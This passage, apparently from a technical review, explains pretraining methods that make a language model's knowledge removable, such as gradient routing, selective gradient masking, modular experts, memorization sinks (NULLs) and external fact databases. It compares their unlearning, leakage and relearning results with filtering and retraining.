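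This reasoning no longer holds once a company publishes the weights, since anyone can then round them, probe them or train them further. It also doesn't help someone who objects to the use of their data, not only to the output. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained without permission on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Blocking the answers to those problems would satisfy an output test, but the model could keep a general skill it learned from the solutions. Whether the model should be allowed to keep that skill depends on whether a model trained without the solutions would also have it.

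## Can a model be trained so that a document's contribution can be switched off?

Ordinary training mixes the effects of all documents in the same weights, and most unlearning methods try to separate them afterwards. Some researchers instead change the training process so that the model learns chosen material in known parts of its network. A developer can later switch those parts off to remove the material. The material can be as broad as biology or as narrow as one Wikipedia article.

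### Sending gradients to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights each piece of text can change. In simplified form, a training step on text z changes weight θᵢ by

change in θᵢ = −η · mᵢ(z) · ∂L(z)/∂θᵢ

Here η is the learning rate and mᵢ(z) is a mask that the developer sets, usually to 1 or 0. The whole model still makes the prediction, but the update changes only the weights with a mask of 1.

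To use this for unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers and train the model so that text in the forget set mainly changes those neurons. They then delete the neurons and train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more of what the model had learned from the forget set than retraining without the labelled stories did.

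Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. The rest of the model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so it learns less from them. Filtering has no such effect, because the model trains as usual on any story the filter misses. But routing also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep, and this effect grew with the amount of routed text.

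A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially made the model worse on both kinds of text tested, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology and 0.03 higher on web text.

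### Tolerating mislabelled documents

The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the outputs of chosen layers, which also alters the gradients of earlier weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute every gradient normally and then discard the unwanted ones. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of each layer for the material to be removed and treats text in one of three ways.

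| Label | Parts of the model that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Material to remove | All | Only the reserved part |
| Clearly other material | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled material ends up in the wrong weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the material to remove, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it:

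leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, since the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. For models trained so that a document's contribution can be switched off, leakage fell as model size grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. For the same performance on other subjects, SGTM removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. In a relearning test, the SGTM model needed 350 steps to reach the loss of a model trained on everything, compared with 325 for a model trained without the biology articles and 50 for one unlearned with RMU. Part of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly weaker overall, since the method wastes the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the training compute.

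Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train several removable modules at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP to each layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. On ordinary text, it sometimes switches on one of these modules at random, so that the rest of the model learns to work with or without them. A developer can then get any combination of subjects from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

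Roland and colleagues compare GRAM with filtering by estimating the fraction of its training a standard model would need to reach the same loss. On children's stories, the topics that were kept averaged 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. One removed topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Both scores are well above zero because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict these stories from stories on other topics. GRAM stayed close to filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Other researchers are extending the idea. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of another kind of model, the mixture of experts.

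The GRAM experiments included at most 20 removable topics. That may be enough for a developer worried about a few dangerous subjects, but not for one who might have to remove the data of any of millions of people.

### One expert for each data owner

A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A router decides which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, but Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, let each owner of a dataset train one separately:

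1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public data.
2. Each owner copies the public model's MLPs and trains the copy on their own data. The original MLPs run alongside the copy, but they and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that the router uses to decide when a token needs this expert.
4. The developer combines the experts and the lists into one model.

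To withdraw, an owner asks the developer to delete their expert and its list. The removal is exact for the same reason as with SISA. It is slightly less than exact if the developer has also tuned all the router's lists together on public text resembling the private data. That step is optional, but a developer who used it would strictly have to repeat it after a withdrawal.

Shi and colleagues combined a public 7-billion-parameter model with experts for seven datasets, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. This raised the average score over 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. A smaller version, with three experts besides the public one, averaged 47.8. Joint training scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with the same data, which took about twice the compute. Keeping the datasets apart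 therefore loses some of what a model could learn from them together.

Withdrawal also matters because models can memorise documents verbatim. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics dataset, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them.

The experts are far too large to handle requests to switch off single pages. Each has about 4 billion parameters, so giving every article in English Wikipedia its own expert would take roughly 26 quadrillion parameters. If Oda's biography were part of the news dataset, switching it off would require switching off the whole dataset.

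### Letting memorised text collect in sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, worked on single passages. They first tried a form of gradient routing in which repeated passages could change only a set of memorisation neurons, and all other text could change only the remaining, general neurons. This made the model worse at predicting new text, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorisation neurons made it worse still, because the two groups had adapted to each other. For example, if the memorisation neurons add 2 to an output that should be 5, the general neurons learn to supply 3, so the output falls to 3 when the memorisation neurons are deleted.

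The proposed solution, MemSinks, lets the general neurons learn from every passage. The remaining neurons form a pool of sinks, and each passage activates its own subset of them every time it appears in training. Because the active sinks differ from passage to passage, the general neurons can't come to depend on any particular ones.

In a small model that had memorised 100 repeated stories, switching off the sinks raised the loss on those stories from almost zero to about two thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching them off closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new text. The models kept the general benefit of the repeated text, but the shared neurons still held some of the memorised wording.

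MemSinks must also recognise a repeated passage to give it the same sinks each time. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions got the wrong sinks, but much less well when half did. This could be a problem with web text, where many copies differ slightly. The tests switched off the whole pool at once, so they did not show whether a developer could remove one passage and keep the others.

### How NULLs gives every article its own switch

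In June 2026, Ghosal and colleagues adapted the sinks to remove one source at a time. They call the resulting models NULLs (natively unlearnable LLMs). The developer has to decide before training starts whether a source is a document, a publisher or a group of related pages.

In their main experiment, every Wikipedia article was a source. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons, which were active for all text, and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. A random number generator picks the 100 sinks, starting from the article's title, so a program can work out the list again whenever it needs it. The only change to the model is a multiplication inside each MLP:

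output = W · [m(source) × activations]

The mask m is 1 for the shared neurons and the article's 100 sinks, and 0 for the other 7,900 sinks.

Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks, so about 75,000 of the roughly 6 million articles share each sink. But two articles have only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common on average, so each article's combination of sinks is almost unique.

### Why a source's own facts settle in its sinks

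Facts specific to an article end up in the sinks because the sinks are overwritten more slowly, even though nothing in the training data marks those facts as specific. The shared neurons change with every document, so other text soon overwrites what they learned from one article. A sink changes only when the model trains on one of that sink's own articles, about one document in 80.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the model needs a total strength of 1 to recall Oda's birthplace. Each time her article comes up in training, the shared neurons and the sinks each gain 40% of the missing strength. Before the article comes up again, other text erases 90% of the shared neurons' strength and 10% of the sinks' strength.

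| Times the article has come up | Left in the shared neurons | Left in the sinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

As the sinks learn the fact, less of it is left to learn, so the shared neurons gain less from each repetition and their share of it shrinks. If many articles state the same fact, training on them keeps restoring it in the shared neurons, so it stays there.

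Tests on a quarter of Wikipedia support this account. When Ghosal and colleagues used a smaller pool of sinks, so that more articles shared each one, the model learned fewer article-specific facts and slightly more of them leaked into the shared neurons. Giving each article more sinks let the model learn more but didn't consistently affect how well it could unlearn.

### Comparing NULLs with retraining

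The Wikipedia model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on the articles seven times. Ghosal and colleagues tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions and scored the answers with the truth ratio. To unlearn an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar article. They compared the result with a model retrained without the target articles.

| Kind of fact | Retrained model | NULLs after switching |
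|---|---|---|
| Unique (only in this article, and not predictable from others) | Gets it wrong | Mostly gets it wrong |
| Inferred (only in this article, but predictable from others) | Gets it right | Still gets it right |
| Shared (in several articles) | Gets it right | Still gets it right |

The middle row is the most impressive. Switching the sinks left the inferred facts in place, as retraining did, whereas a method that suppressed everything in the article would have removed them too. NULLs could still have recalled the unique facts but mostly didn't, while the retrained model gets them wrong by definition.

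Unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, using up to five training passes over the target article, damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as it removed the target's own facts.

Before any unlearning, the model did about as well as a standard one of the same size. It recalled a similar amount from Wikipedia, and its average accuracy on four general tests was 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for the standard model. But in the knowledge tests, the researchers switched on the right article's sinks themselves. In ordinary use, a program would have to compare the prompt with 6 million articles and pick the most similar. If the program picks the wrong article, the model may not give the right answer. There is also no way yet to use the sinks of two articles when a question needs both.

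### Removing the Harry Potter books

Ghosal and colleagues also tested a much larger source. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text, divided into 5,000 groups by subject, and on the seven Harry Potter books, which formed one more group. Given the opening words of the first book, the model continued with characters and places from the series when the books' sinks were on, but wrote about a city council when the sinks of the nearest other group were on instead.

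Switching the sinks brought the model close to one retrained without the books, both in its loss on their text and in its answers to 200 questions about them. Prompts optimised by a program to extract the text worked no better on this model than on the retrained one.

NULLs differed most clearly from ordinary unlearning in the relearning test. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on some of the text from the books and measured the loss on the rest. A standard model unlearned with NPO returned to its pre-unlearning loss within 10 steps. The NULLs model learned at almost the same rate as the retrained model, which suggests that its shared neurons held little information about the books beyond what it had learned from the web text.

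### Switching off is not the same as deleting

In all these tests, the sinks' weights stayed in the model. Like suppression, switching sinks off is enough for a hosted model but not for one with published weights, because anyone who knows an article's title can work out its 100 sinks and switch them back on. The relearning test didn't include an attacker who did this.

Ghosal and colleagues mention that a developer can delete a source permanently by setting the weights of its sinks to zero. They did not test this, and with 6 million articles it would affect many others. Deleting the 100 sinks in each layer that serve Oda's article would remove at least one sink in a given layer from about 72% of all other articles. One deletion would probably do little harm, since those articles would lose only about 1% of their sinks on average. But the damage adds up. With randomly chosen sinks, the share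 of the pool left after n deletions is about

(1 − 100/8,000)ⁿ

After 80 deletions, only 37% of the sinks would remain. A developer could use a larger pool, or batch requests and retrain occasionally, but a public model with thousands of deletion requests would need a better method.

### Keeping facts in a database

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights altogether. An ordinary chatbot with a search tool has learned many facts in training as well, so deleting a page from the search index doesn't make it forget what the page said. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look facts up instead of memorising them:

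1. A language model marks the facts in the training text and stores each one in a database, for example as (Oda Brekkhus, birthplace) → Bergen.
2. It inserts a lookup into the text at the point where the fact is needed, followed by the stored value.
3. Training uses the ordinary loss but leaves out the tokens of the returned values. The model learns to write the lookup, but this part of the text doesn't train it to predict "Bergen".
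4. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest entry and adds its value to the text.

The database had 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. When a model with 382 million parameters used it to write biographies, 31.9% of the model's statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for the same kind of model without a database and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B. To unlearn facts about TOFU's invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted those facts from the database. The model then passed the benchmark's forget quality test with no loss of general ability.

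*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores short pieces of the original text, so facts no longer have to fit the form of a subject, a relation and a value. The model searches for these pieces with its hidden state instead of writing out a query. Wikipedia produced about 240 million entries, and adding web text brought the total to 2.2 billion. On a test of short factual questions, the 360-million-parameter model scored about as well as GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from 2024. Each entry also links to its source document, so a developer could find everything stored from Oda's biography without knowing which facts to look for.

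Databases take up much more space than weights do. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) criticises them for storing raw text. It instead keeps rare knowledge in separate blocks of weights, and the model loads blocks according to the context.

### What stays behind after a database deletion

A deleted fact could survive in the weights or in other database entries. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (July 2026), Raeesi and Roed checked both places in the 382-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had released. For each fact, they deleted the entry and any version of it under other names. They then asked the model about the fact with lookups on and again with lookups off. A right answer with lookups off would have to come from the weights.

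In 12,228 such tests, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with lookups off. With lookups on, the result depended on the database. Raeesi and Roed used the released database and built several small ones to make deletion harder.

| Database | Right before deletion | Right after deletion, lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
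| Facts stored only under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Extra entries with similar subjects and different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Extra entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one case from the last row, they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States. The search then found an entry for the seat of the country's government, which also listed Washington, D.C. A lookup of Oda's birthplace could reach her hospital record in the same way. One of the audit's settings probably made this more common, because the program returned the closest entry even when it was a poor match.

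The result for the weights is encouraging but limited, because Raeesi and Roed checked only what the model wrote. The model had learned to look facts up, so it might fail to state a fact from memory even if its weights contained some trace of it. They did not use probes or a relearning test to look for such traces. The method also depends on the program that marks facts in the training text, since the model can memorise any fact that the program misses.

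### What the developer has to decide in advance

Most of these methods can't help remove a fact from a model that is already in use. Gradient routing, NULLs and the database models all record where material goes during training, and an existing model has no such record. FlexOlmo can add removable experts to an existing model, and Shi and colleagues did so with one trained on 4 trillion tokens, but what the model had learned from those tokens remains as hard to remove as before.

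The developer also has to guess what people will ask to have removed. If each publisher is a source, a newspaper can withdraw all its articles at once, but Oda can't have one story removed. She can if each page is a source, but someone still has to find her pages. Ghosal and colleagues tested only requests that matched the sources they had chosen.

If a fact appears in many sources, removing one of them leaves the fact in the model, just as retraining without that source would. If the developer switched off only Oda's biography, the program would probably switch to the news story's sinks, and the model could still answer "Bergen". These models therefore make it much easier to remove pages that mention her, but no easier to find them.

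Nobody has shown that the separation in NULLs survives post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. If that training includes a question about Oda with the answer "Bergen", the shared neurons could learn the fact from it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss that preserves the separation, but they haven't tried it. Their models also had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

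### Using the switches for attribution

A model that can run with or without a source offers a direct way to measure that source's effect. If *f* is the probability of an answer, then

effect of the source = *f*(its sinks on) − *f*(its sinks off)

This doesn't require gradients, a Hessian or a second training run. Ghosal and colleagues propose it for tracing outputs and finding training data that adds little, but have not established that it works.

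This kind of training might help when several documents support the same fact, a case where removing one document at a time works badly. Suppose the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 60% with the biography's sinks on, 55% with the news story's sinks on, and 15% with the sinks of a page about an unrelated engineer. The biography and the news story would both stand out. But if training on the two together had stored the fact in the shared neurons, the probability could be near 60% in all three cases, and neither would stand out.

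The Wikipedia tests don't show which of these happens. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article, they switched on the most similar one, which may also have stated the shared facts. Those facts could have survived in the shared neurons or in the second article's sinks. The difference matters for attribution but not for unlearning one article.

Computation could also be a problem, because testing every article for one answer would mean running the model about 6 million times. A developer could test only the articles most similar to the question, but this would bring back the bias of a text search.
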